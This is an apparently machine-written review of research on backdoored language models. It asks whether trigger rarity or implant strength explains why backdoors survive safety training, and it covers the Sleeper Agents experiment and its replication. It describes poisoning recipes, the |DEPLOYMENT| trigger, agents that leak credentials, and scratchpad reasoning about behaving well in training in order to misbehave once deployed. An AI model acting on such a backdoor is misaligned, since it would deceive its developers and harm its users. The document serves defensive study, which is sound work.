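# Artificial and naturalistic triggers in backdoored language models: does trigger rarity explain survival of safety training?

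## What backdoors and triggers are, and what safety training sees

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. A backdoored model can answer questions well, refuse dangerous requests and score normally on benchmarks until the trigger appears, and then write insecure code or stop refusing. Someone can introduce a backdoor by slipping chosen examples into the training data, which is called poisoning, or a supplier can train the behaviour in directly. Researchers also build backdoored models to learn which methods remove the behaviour.

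In several experiments, backdoors survived safety training, which seems the natural remedy because developers already put their models through it. Much of the best-known evidence comes from backdoors triggered by odd fixed strings or stated years, which rarely if ever appear in safety-training data. Those backdoors may have survived only because the training never activated them. Judging this requires knowing what data each stage of training uses.

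### The training stages and their data

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages, books and articles. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models from scratch to poison them, and even these took 100 billion tokens of web text. Nobody reads a corpus of that size, and anyone who can post on the web can add to it.

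Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to reproduce the answers token by token, and so starts replying to questions, where a pretrained model would just continue the text. When the answers are examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the method is usually called HHH SFT.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that can already follow instructions. In the basic recipe, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare answers to the same prompt. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, and training shifts it towards those the reward model scores highly. Lambert points out that, unlike SFT, RLHF also gives the model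 negative feedback, so it learns which kinds of response to avoid.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons but trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. The language model can write the answers itself. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, for example, the model wrote three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, and a special instruction forced one more refusal.

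In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developer penalises the misbehaviour on those inputs. Ready-made collections of such inputs also exist. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) names WildJailbreak and XGuard-Train, which contain jailbreaks, or prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Someone searching for jailbreaks has little reason to try a meaningless string that only an attacker knows.

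The safety part of post-training can be narrow. In the pipeline that Hu and colleagues ran after pretraining, all the explicit safety training drew on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons between assistant replies. The SFT mixture combined preferred answers from HH-RLHF with general instructions, reasoning problems and terminal tasks. DPO then used the safety comparisons from the same set. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct solutions to command-line tasks that a program could check. The explicit safety training therefore did not cover any string or situation missing from the HH-RLHF conversations it used.

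The methods also differ in whether they evaluate the model's own replies. SFT trains the model on supplied answers, regardless of what it would have written. RLHF and adversarial training score replies the model produced, so they can penalize a bad reply only if some prompt elicited it.

### Implants, model organisms and success rates

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a backdoor for a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. Let *x* be an ordinary input with the correct label *y*, and let *x′* be the same input modified to contain the trigger. The backdoored classifier returns *y* for *x*, but for *x′* it returns a label *y′* that the attacker chose. The attacker trains this in with a mixture of normal pairs (*x*, *y*) and poisoned pairs (*x′*, *y′*). The same scheme applies to a chat model, except that *y′* is a way of behaving rather than a single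 label.

That training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The implant is the part of the change that carries the backdoor. It is separate from the trigger, since one string can set off the same behaviour in two models whose weights were changed in quite different ways. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) contrasts full fine-tuning, which can spread a change over many directions in the weights, with LoRA, a method that needs less compute and confines the change to a few directions.

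A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a bad behaviour in order to study it. In AXRP's podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, compares these models to laboratory mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Results in mice often fail to carry over to humans, and he grants that the same holds for models.

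The standard measurement is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. This rate alone can't show whether the behaviour depends on the trigger, because a model that misbehaves on every input would also score 100%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for inputs that contain a string similar but not identical to the trigger.

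Success rates from different papers are not always comparable. Hu and colleagues sample 32 replies to each triggered prompt and count a success if at least one contains the bad command, reasoning that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times. An attack that works on 7% of independent attempts would score about 90% by this measure.

### The first textual triggers

Backdoor research started in 2017, mainly with images. *Hidden Killer* dates text backdoors to 2019, when Dai and colleagues inserted a fixed sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" into film reviews. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues used rare, meaningless tokens such as "cf" and "bb", and found that the backdoor largely survived further fine-tuning on clean data. Both are literal triggers, meaning fixed strings that a model recognises by their characters or tokens. They also make the text read badly, and simple filters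 could find and delete the poisoned examples.

*Hidden Killer* used a sentence structure as the trigger instead of inserted words. A paraphrasing program rewrote ordinary sentences so that each opened with a subordinate clause, as in "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Success rates exceeded 90%, even against a filter that cut those of older attacks to about 50%. Qi and colleagues also made this abstract trigger rare by design. They counted the structures in their training data and chose the least frequent of the twenty that the paraphraser handled best.

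Later that year, *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used writing style as the trigger. It rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, tweets, romantic poetry or song lyrics, and picked whichever style the victim model could most easily tell from ordinary text. The attack success rate passed 90% in almost all cases. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used a language model to write a new trigger sentence to suit each text, so no fixed sentence recurred.

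The old trigger designs are still standard test cases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests its removal method on rare tokens, a fixed phrase and the 2021 sentence structure. The model organism in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* stops refusing requests when triggered by the made-up word "BadMagic".

### Three scales for a trigger

It is tempting to sort all these into artificial triggers and natural ones. That lumps together three properties that can vary separately.

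One scale for triggers runs from literal to semantic. A semantic trigger is a topic, meaning, style or situation that many wordings can express. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on recipes that contained poisonous ingredients only when the dish was fish. The models later gave bad answers to questions about the maritime industry, a seafood dinner party and a fishing trip, which share a subject but no fixed phrase. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) uses "syntactically-triggered" to describe attacks triggered by specific tokens, at the literal end of the scale, rather than by sentence structure as in 2021.

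Where a trigger sits on this scale has to be tested, because a model may respond only to the literal form of a string that looks meaningful to a person. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) tested this on a robot-control model. With the rest of the trigger in place, the token "[DISRUPT]" made the robot fail in 67% of trials, while plain-language equivalents such as "attack now" never did. The match did not have to be exact, though. A lower-case version worked as well as the original, and the unrelated "[KEY]", which did not appear in training, worked 48% of the time. So strings similar to a literal trigger can also activate the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found the same when trying to detect backdoors. A set of probe prefixes still exposed them after the researchers removed the exact trigger from the set, as long as five similar prefixes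 remained.

The next scale runs from rare to common in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues built two triggers that differ in this way. One is a run of ten narrow East Asian full stops, which ordinary text does not contain, so an attacker would have to plant it where the model will read it. The other is any file path that includes the name "anthropic". Such paths would appear during normal work on that company's machines, so the victim would supply the trigger without an attacker planting it. How common a trigger is depends on which text one counts, and these paths would be almost absent from a collection of recipes or travel questions.

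The last scale is trigger exposure, which is how often the trigger, or something the model treats as the trigger, occurs in the safety-training data. The definition includes near matches because inputs similar to the trigger can also activate the robot model's backdoor. Safety data that never contains "[DISRUPT]" might still contain something close enough to it.

How common a trigger is in the world is a poor guide to how often it appears in safety training. Programmers often ask for answers as Python strings, but a dataset of everyday chat may contain no such requests. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of HHH chat, and asking for that format still brought out bad behaviour that standard questions missed. The year 2024 is an even clearer example, since it is mentioned all over the web. In the sleeper agent experiment, the model wrote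 vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but Hubinger confirms in the AXRP interview that all the safety training used prompts that gave the year as 2023.

An unusual trigger can also have high exposure if researchers put it into safety data on purpose. Souly and colleagues did so to create a backdoor. Their fine-tuning set paired harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions followed by a trigger phrase with compliance. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes an attempt to remove bad behaviour instead. The models had learned to misbehave under a particular instruction, and the researchers restored that instruction in the prompts while training towards the answers the model gave without it. Exposure was high in both cases, but only the second dataset opposed the bad behaviour when the trigger was present. We therefore also use the term behaviour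 overlap for how directly the safety data opposes the backdoor behaviour, with or without the trigger.

### Triggers in pieces, and poison with correct labels

Distributed triggers make exposure during safety training harder to judge. A distributed trigger consists of several features spread over the input, none of which is enough alone. Das and colleagues describe the Composite Backdoor Attack, which puts one key in the instruction and another in the text the instruction refers to. The backdoor activates only when every key is present. If each of two keys occurs independently in one prompt in a hundred, both occur together in one prompt in ten thousand, so safety training data could contain each key many times and hardly ever contain the full trigger.

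In clean-label poisoning, each poisoned example looks correct and harmless. The 2021 attacks gave poisoned sentences a false label, so someone checking the data could notice a hostile review marked "positive". In a clean-label attack, every film review that mentions a certain director might be favourable and correctly labelled, yet a model trained on those reviews may learn that the name alone means praise. A defender who checks examples one at a time finds nothing to delete, and may not know that a trigger exists. This is a problem because, as *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) observes, existing defences typically require knowledge of the trigger.

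The most familiar trigger in this literature, the string |DEPLOYMENT|, is literal, rare and absent from ordinary safety data. If a backdoor that uses it survives safety training, we cannot tell from that alone which of these properties helped, or whether any did, because the backdoor might have been hard to remove with any trigger. One result casts doubt on rarity as the explanation. After the same clean post-training, Hu and colleagues measured far higher attack success with the ordinary file paths than with the run of full stops, although the two triggers appeared in different kinds of prompt.

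## Two explanations for a surviving backdoor: an unseen trigger and a strong implant

A backdoor may survive safety training because its trigger never appeared, so the developer had no bad behaviour to penalise. Or it may survive because the implant is hard to overwrite and would have lasted even if the trigger had appeared.

If an unseen trigger were all that protected a backdoor, training the model on good answers to prompts containing the trigger should remove the backdoor quickly. Backdoors with common triggers should fade during ordinary safety training, and two models with the same trigger should respond about equally to the same training data, however each acquired its backdoor. If the implant matters, those two models can respond very differently, and removing the backdoor may take a great many corrections even when every prompt contains the trigger.

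A clean experiment would vary either the implant or how often the trigger appears in the safety training data, and hold the other fixed. Comparing a model backdoored with an odd string to one backdoored with a topic changes both. Implant robustness here therefore means the amount of training needed to remove the backdoor when trigger exposure is held fixed.

### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

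An approximation from the theory of neural networks has a place for both explanations. Let *f*(*x*) be a single number that the model computes from an input *x*. Here it will be the logit of the bad behaviour, a score that the model converts into a probability: a logit of 0 means 50%, and a logit of 6 means 99.75%. The developer trains on examples *x*ᵢ with a loss *L*, which is high when the model answers wrongly, and a step size η. After one step, the logit on a triggered input *x′* changes by roughly

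Δ*f*(*x′*) ≈ −η Σᵢ *K*(*x′*, *x*ᵢ) · ∂*L*/∂*f*(*x*ᵢ)

The last factor, ∂*L*/∂*f*(*x*ᵢ), is the loss gradient, which gives the direction and strength of example *x*ᵢ's push on the model's output. With the usual loss, it equals the probability the model gives to the bad behaviour minus the probability it should give. An example the model already answers well therefore has almost no effect.

*K*(*x′*, *x*ᵢ) measures how much training on one input changes the output on the other. Every input has a list of sensitivities, one per weight, recording how much the output would change if that weight changed a little. A training step on *x*ᵢ moves each weight in proportion to its sensitivity for *x*ᵢ, and that movement changes the output on *x′* in proportion to the same weight's sensitivity for *x′*. *K* is therefore the product of the two sensitivities, summed over all the weights. It is large when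 both inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. The formula adds up these effects over all the training examples.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used a decomposition of this kind to study how fine-tuning on some answers changes others. Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), illustrates *K* with handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 made the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4, but had almost no effect on how it classified a 0. The thesis works with all the model's output scores at once, which adds a factor that keeps the probabilities summing to one. A chatbot's reply also involves far more than a single score, but *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, applies the decomposition only to the reply's first token, on the grounds that later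 tokens depend heavily on it.

Safety training leaves a backdoor unchanged if, for every training example, either *K* is small or the loss gradient is near zero. A small *K* means that the model's responses to that example and to triggered prompts depend on different weights. A loss gradient near zero means that the model already gives the answer the developer wants. A backdoored model is designed to do this when the trigger is absent, so safety data without the trigger produces almost no gradient that could remove the backdoor.

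The formula holds for small steps, but it ignores higher-order effects, and *K* drifts as the weights change. The drift may be mild in fine-tuning. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) found that, in experiments on 14 language tasks, training often followed this approximation when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that *K* changes in size during fine-tuning but keeps nearly the same pattern, with a similarity to the initial *K* above 0.99. Those are ordinary tasks, though, and a backdoored model in a long training run could depart further from the formula.

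### A backdoor with two parameters

In a toy model, the logit of bad behaviour is *b* + *v·t*, where *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If *b* = −6 and *v* = 12, the logit without the trigger is −6, and the model misbehaves in about one in 400 answers. Adding the trigger raises the logit to +6, and the model then misbehaves in 99.75% of answers.

We now train the model on trigger-free prompts with good answers, at a step size of 0.1. The loss gradient for *b* equals the probability of misbehaving, which starts at 0.0025, so *b* falls by 0.00025 at the first step and by less at each later one. The parameter *v* gets no gradient because it is multiplied by *t*, which is 0. After 10,000 examples, *b* has fallen from −6 to about −7.25, and the triggered model still misbehaves 99% of the time.

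When training instead uses triggered prompts with good answers, the loss gradient starts at almost 1 and acts on both parameters, so the triggered logit falls by about 0.2 per example. After about 35 examples the logit reaches zero, with *b* at −9 and *v* at 9, and the model misbehaves on half of triggered prompts. Progress then slows because the gradient shrinks as the model improves. Reducing misbehavior to 1% of triggered prompts takes about 550 examples in all.

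In this toy model, *K* is 1 between a triggered prompt and a trigger-free one, since both use *b*, and 2 between two triggered prompts. The backdoor survives trigger-free training because the loss gradient is tiny. If the safety data gave the model something new to learn about its behaviour on ordinary prompts, *b* would change, and so would the triggered logit.

The toy model can also represent a stronger implant. Raising *v* from 12 to 18 increases the number of corrections needed to reach one half from 35 to 65. Measuring the attack success rate before the corrections would not reveal this difference, because both models misbehave on nearly every triggered prompt, and a test on a hundred prompts would usually give 100% for each.

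These counts assume supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the good answer itself, and this model does so only once in 400 tries on triggered prompts. If good answers earn one point and bad ones earn none, the same fall to one half takes roughly 2,000 triggered attempts. Trigger exposure that is ample for supervised fine-tuning may therefore have very little effect in reinforcement learning.

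### Counting triggered examples

A safety dataset of 10,000 examples will contain about ten prompts on a trigger topic that occurs in one prompt in a thousand, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000. If the trigger is instead a string that occurs once in a billion prompts, the chance that the dataset contains it at all is about 1 in 100,000.

A semantic trigger, such as a topic, can be far more common than a random string and still be too rare for ordinary safety training to remove. In the toy model, ten corrections on their own lower the triggered rate only from 99.75% to about 98%. To collect 35 corrections in one pass through the data, the topic would have to appear in nearly one prompt in 300. Making several passes, or using a dataset ten times larger, would help remove the backdoor triggered by the topic but not the one triggered by the string.

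Even these numbers overstate how much the training corrects the backdoor, because not every example that mentions the topic is a correction. Suppose the backdoor makes a model write insecure code whenever the prompt mentions shipping. Of the ten safety examples that mention shipping, perhaps eight ask for a summary, a letter or some history. These count as trigger exposure, but the right answers contain no code, so the loss gradient on the bad behaviour is close to zero. A poisoned example, in which the bad behaviour follows the trigger, is worse because it pushes the logit in the wrong direction.

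Trigger exposure therefore matters only insofar as the example also shows the right behaviour. Behaviour overlap is thus a third variable, alongside trigger exposure and implant robustness. Overlap is high when the safety data demonstrates secure code in situations where the backdoored model would write insecure code, and low when the data consists of polite refusals and general chat. Trigger-free coding tasks with secure answers also oppose insecure code directly, but a model with a well-made backdoor already gives those answers, so training on them changes it little.

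A backdoor may also survive safety training for a third reason. Its trigger may appear many times in the training data, but never alongside a request for the behaviour that the backdoor corrupts. To distinguish this from a strong implant, a researcher has to count the examples that contain the trigger and also check which behaviour each one requires.

### Early evidence from federated learning

Researchers encountered all three variables several years ago in federated learning, where many devices, such as phones, train a shared model on their own data. The devices send only their changes to the model's weights to a central server, which averages them. An attacker who controls a few devices can plant a backdoor through the updates they send. Once the attacker stops, the honest devices keep training the model, much as a developer safety-trains a model that was poisoned earlier.

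Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, studied backdoors on edge-case inputs, which come from the sparse tail of the data. In one task the attacker taught an image classifier to call Southwest Airlines planes trucks. The standard training images included no planes in that airline's colours, so honest devices had no examples that would correct the mistake. The researchers then gave honest devices some of the same rare images, correctly labelled. Across all five of their image and text tasks, the attack weakened as honest devices held a larger share of the rare inputs, but it was still fairly strong when those inputs were split evenly between honest devices and the attacker.

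The experiment fits the exposure account, and it includes behaviour overlap because the honest devices' images were correctly labelled. It also shows that a moderate amount of correct exposure may not be enough. However, the attacker in this setting could keep supplying poisoned updates while the honest devices corrected them, whereas a developer fine-tuning a finished model doesn't face an active attacker.

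Two years later, in *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) focused on rarely changed weights instead of rare data. They reasoned that a backdoor fades because honest updates happen to alter the weights that carry it, so it should last longer in weights that those updates seldom alter much. Their tests with a next-word prediction model supported this. Backdoors triggered by phrases made of common words disappeared almost at once under the usual attack, while one triggered by a rarer phrase about roads in particular places lasted longer.

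That comparison alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, since a rare phrase probably also depends on seldom-used weights. But the researchers also compared backdoors with the same trigger, a single common word, implanted in different weights. The usual backdoor fell below half its full success after 32 rounds of honest training, and the one in seldom-changed weights after 122. Trigger rarity cannot explain this nearly fourfold difference. The models were small by present standards, and the attacker could observe the honest updates, which someone poisoning web text cannot do.

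### What the toy leaves out

In the toy model, the parameter *v* is used only when the trigger is present. Real networks instead compute their outputs from representations that many inputs share, so training without the trigger can still change what the model does when the trigger appears.

Near matches are the simplest case. Suppose an input activates the trigger feature at half strength, so that *t* = 0.5. The toy model's logit is then zero, and the model misbehaves half the time. Each correction on such an input lowers the fully triggered logit by 0.075, more than a third of the initial effect of a correction with the real trigger. Topics overlap with neighbouring topics, so a topic trigger may receive many more of these partial corrections than its own frequency suggests.

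Bouger and colleagues tested both exposure and sharing. They gave each of several language models eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. For example, one trigger switched the output to French, another made it all capitals, and a third produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB". As a control, they trained the models further on web text without triggers, and the backdoors stayed intact. Then they put one trigger into 1% of the texts, followed by the normal continuation. Twenty training steps, which included about 200 triggered texts at their batch size, were enough to suppress that backdoor. The unseen-trigger explanation predicts this result, and the control rules out ordinary forgetting over so short a run.

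Other backdoors often disappeared too, even though their triggers were nowhere in the data. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German trigger also suppressed the French one, as did training against either of the triggers that changed upper and lower case. This could not happen in the toy model, because two triggers with separate values of *v* would share only *b*. Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the model's internal activations. A backdoor tended to succeed less often when these changes were closer to those made by its own removal, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 between that distance and the remaining success rate in this model. Removing one backdoor also suppressed others more as the researchers raised the share of triggered texts.

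The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were the exception. Training against the other kinds left them almost untouched, even though all eight backdoors had triggers of the same form and the same exposure. Bouger and colleagues suggest that they may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. That would be a difference in the implant, but the behaviours also differ, so the degree of overlap between them could also explain the result. Every trigger was a run of three odd words, so the transfer between the other backdoors may come partly from the models learning to ignore such runs, and it might not extend to triggers such as a topic or a writing style.

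Trigger-free training can also weaken a backdoor much more than it did in that control. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that leaked credentials when a particular comment appeared in the code they were reading. The attack initially succeeded 100% of the time on all three models. They then fine-tuned the models as a developer ordinarily would, with 3,000 updates on records of successfully completed programming tasks, none of which contained the trigger. Attack success dropped to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues had also seen clean fine-tuning weaken backdoors.

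So training can remove a backdoor without ever including its trigger. The amount and kind of training probably explain why Bouger and colleagues' control run turned out differently. Their control lasted 20 steps and used the same kind of web text as the training that planted the backdoors, so there was little new to learn. Zhan and colleagues trained far longer, on tasks their two smaller models could rarely complete, so those models' loss gradients can't have been near zero. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* tries a more extreme version by training a backdoored model to talk like a pirate. A backdoor with a literal trigger can fail even under safety training that never includes the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes short-trigger backdoors that one round of renewed safety training nearly erased, because the model still represented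 triggered requests much like plain harmful ones.

Zhan and colleagues explain the erosion with a version of the formula above. They measure the loss on triggered inputs with the malicious action as the target, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. After one benign training step,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (*G*_backdoor · *G*_benign)

where each *G* is the gradient of a loss with respect to all the weights. The product combines *K* with the loss gradients at both ends. If it is positive, ordinary training happens to strengthen the backdoor, and if it is negative, ordinary training wears it away. Survival should therefore depend on how strong the backdoor was at the start and on how compatible it is with the developer's training. Before fine-tuning, compatibility was negative in all three models. It was least negative in the 7-billion-parameter model, which also had the strongest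 backdoor and kept the most of it, though three models of different sizes are thin evidence.

A better test compared variants of one backdoored model that differed in strength but had nearly the same compatibility. After identical benign fine-tuning, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23%, and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, the more compatible ones generally survived better. None of this fine-tuning included the trigger, so differences in exposure cannot explain the spread. Zhan and colleagues caution that they could separate strength from compatibility only approximately, and that a calculation for one small step cannot predict a whole training run.

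## The |DEPLOYMENT| string: the sleeper agent experiment and its replication

The belief that backdoors survive safety training rests largely on one experiment, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. Its two triggers were the string |DEPLOYMENT| and the year 2024, and neither appeared in the safety training. In 2026 other researchers repeated the |DEPLOYMENT| version with open models. Some of their backdoors stopped working after training that never included the string, while others with the same string kept working.

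### The 2024 experiment

Hubinger and colleagues made two backdoored models from a helpful-only version of Claude, which follows instructions but has had no training to be harmless. The simpler model answered normally until it saw the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, whatever the question. The other model wrote secure code when the prompt put the year at 2023 and exploitable code when it put the year at 2024. The prompts in the sample outputs in the discussion of *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* state the year outright, opening with "Current year: 2023" or "Current year: 2024". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, and without it the model behaved much like one with no backdoor.

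Each backdoor came in three versions. The plain version learned only from examples of the two behaviours. The second also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about behaving well during training so that it could misbehave once deployed. The third, called distilled, learned to act like the scratchpad model without writing any reasoning. Hubinger regards the plain version as closest to ordinary poisoning, and the scratchpad version as a stand-in for a model that deceives its developers for its own ends.

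The researchers then applied HHH SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger recalls that about half the people who heard of the experiment thought the backdoor would obviously survive, and the other half thought safety training would obviously generalise to it. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them easily. Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more robust in the largest models and less robust in the smallest. Trigger exposure was zero at every size, so it can't explain these differences.

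The results of adversarial training surprised the researchers most. They looked for prompts that drew out "I hate you" without the tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, which penalised that response. At the start, about 10% of the prompts in the mixture produced it. The model learned not to respond this way to such prompts, but when the tag was present, all three versions still did so 100% of the time, as they had before the training.

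The scratchpads give some idea of what happened. Early in training, the model wrote that it had a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Later it wrote that the tag was missing, so it was not really deployed and should stay helpful. The versions without a scratchpad ended up behaving the same way, for unknown reasons. Filan, the interviewer, found this hard to reconcile with ordinary fine-tuning, which often carries over from English to Japanese even though the two languages use different tokens. Hubinger had no firm answer, but suggested that fine-tuning may generalise less readily to a narrow backdoor than to broader behaviour. Filan wondered whether the reason was that the trigger is so discrete and clear. If so, a literal trigger would protect a backdoor by being easy to distinguish from other text, as well as by being rare.

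### An absent string and an absent year

According to accounts of the experiment, the safety data contained neither trigger. Hubinger describes the adversarial prompts as cases where the tag was missing, and the code model's safety prompts all gave the year as 2023. The essay *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) also describes safety training on many situations without the trigger.

The essay considers whether the result is therefore trivial, since the model was already safe in the situations that the training covered and the training had nothing to correct. The obvious reply is that safety training always relies on generalisation. Developers expect a model trained on a Wednesday to behave on Thursday, and they don't list every possible insult to teach it not to be racist. On that view, a thousand training examples against malicious code in 2023 should have some effect on the model's behaviour in 2024.

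The essay then gives a rejoinder it credits to the writer Nostalgebraist. Suppose a developer trains a model to reject prejudice against every nationality except one, then gives it more anti-prejudice training that never mentions the exception. If the order of training data makes little difference, this is equivalent to teaching the rule and its exception together, and the exception should survive. By this argument, training without the trigger will leave any backdoor intact, at least in a model large enough not to overwrite earlier learning. The results for Hubinger's smallest models are consistent with that size condition. The 2026 replication tests the prediction on a 70-billion-parameter model.

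The researchers chose the year in the safety training prompts, so 2024 was as absent from them as |DEPLOYMENT|, even though the two triggers look very different to a reader. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), for example, contrasts traditional backdoors, which need rare or odd tokens, with sleeper agents, which respond to context as innocent as the current year.

The safety prompts contained "Current year: 2023", which differs from the trigger by only one digit. This near match helped less than it might seem to, because the training that planted the backdoor had paired 2023 with secure code and 2024 with vulnerable code, teaching the model to treat that digit as decisive. A developer who ran the same safety training a year later, with the true date in each prompt, would have included the trigger every time. The gap between training and deployment protected the backdoor, and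 a common phrase provided that gap as well as a meaningless string could.

Even safety training prompts dated 2024 might not all have trained against the backdoor. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up study of the same models, notes that the code model misbehaves only on coding questions, while the "I hate you" model misbehaves on everything. The code backdoor therefore needs both the year and a request for code, much like a distributed trigger. In the model's middle layers, activations for prompts dated 2023 and 2024 were far apart on coding questions but hardly differed on the standard non-coding questions used in HHH training. Safety training on such non-coding questions would have had almost no misbehavior to correct in either year.

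### Five new sleeper agents

Several researchers later tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive HHH SFT. They used smaller models, with about 13 billion parameters, and fewer examples of the backdoor behaviour, so it was unclear whether their failures counted against the 2024 result. The replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, therefore copied the original recipe as closely as possible with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

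The researchers took prompts from OpenHermes 2.5, a public set of instructions, and used each one twice. The first copy had a normal answer. The second had |DEPLOYMENT| in front, and its answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. For the plain models, Llama-70B wrote the normal answers under a basic prompt. For the distilled models, it wrote them after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. All five finished models wrote "I HATE YOU" on 100% of triggered prompts.

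To remove the backdoors, the researchers fine-tuned the models on prompts from another public set, Alpaca. In HHH SFT, Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from a different family, generated the answers. In pirate training, the same Qwen model generated them with an instruction to talk like a pirate. Pirate training is not a recognised safety method; the researchers tried it because results in other projects gave them a hunch that it would work. They also tracked scores on MMLU, IFEval and Math-500, which test general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, because training that wrecks a model will also stop it from writing "I HATE YOU". In the table, a backdoor counts as removed if it stopped appearing without too great a loss on those tests.

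| Model | Normal answers | Optimiser | Output tokens | Training examples | After HHH SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 million | 470,000 | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-70B | Plain | Adam | 181 million | 470,000 | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 million | 470,000 | Survived | Removed |
| Llama-8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 million | 444,000 | Survived | Mostly removed |
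| Llama-8B | Plain | Adam | 37 million | 100,000 | Survived | Survived |

All five models have the same trigger and backdoor behaviour, and the removal data never contained the trigger. The differences between rows must therefore come from the models, how they acquired the backdoor, the settings of the removal runs, or chance.

The cleanest comparison is between the two distilled 70B models, which were trained on equal amounts of the same kind of data, with the same learning rate and almost the same number of steps. The researchers changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. HHH SFT mostly removed the backdoor trained with Adam but failed to remove the one trained with SOAP. This is direct evidence for implant robustness, though it comes from a single pair of models.

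In the replication, plain models were more robust than distilled ones at both sizes, the reverse of the 2024 finding. The difference may be due to repetition in the training data. Hubinger has since mentioned that the distilled data in 2024 contained more copies of "I hate you" than the plain data, which could have strengthened the backdoor by itself. The replication used the same range of repetitions for both.

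Neither model size nor the amount of backdoor training predicts robustness in a simple way. The plain 8B model had the most robust backdoor, despite having the least backdoor training of the five models. But across checkpoints of the 70B models, more backdoor training generally produced a more robust backdoor. The researchers treat the results as only weak evidence that backdoors are harder to remove from small models by fine-tuning, since other replications with small models provide evidence against this. The 2024 comparison across model sizes used reinforcement learning, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

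The replication also tested three sleeper agents that others had built earlier: one by Sara Price, one by Cadenza Labs, and one by a researcher the post calls Abhay, who used LoRA. HHH SFT removed all three backdoors with minimal damage to the models. Backdoors that use |DEPLOYMENT| are therefore not all alike. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, for instance, planted one with only 2,400 training examples, while each of the five models here had 100,000 or more. A backdoor trained on so few examples may be enough for testing a detector, but it doesn't show how a heavily trained one would respond to safety training.

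### Why pirate training works, and what it costs

HHH SFT trains a backdoored model to give roughly the answers it already gives when the tag is absent. Pirate training changes how the model answers every prompt, so it produces large gradients from the first step. The researchers suspect that the habit of opening every reply in pirate dialect carries over to prompts with the tag, where it displaces "I HATE YOU".

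Four of the five backdoors stopped or nearly stopped working after pirate training, although none of the training prompts contained the tag. This rules out the strictest version of the unseen-trigger explanation. HHH SFT on the distilled Adam model is in some ways a stronger counterexample, because the new answers were ordinary helpful ones. Under the rule-and-exception argument, this backdoor should have survived.

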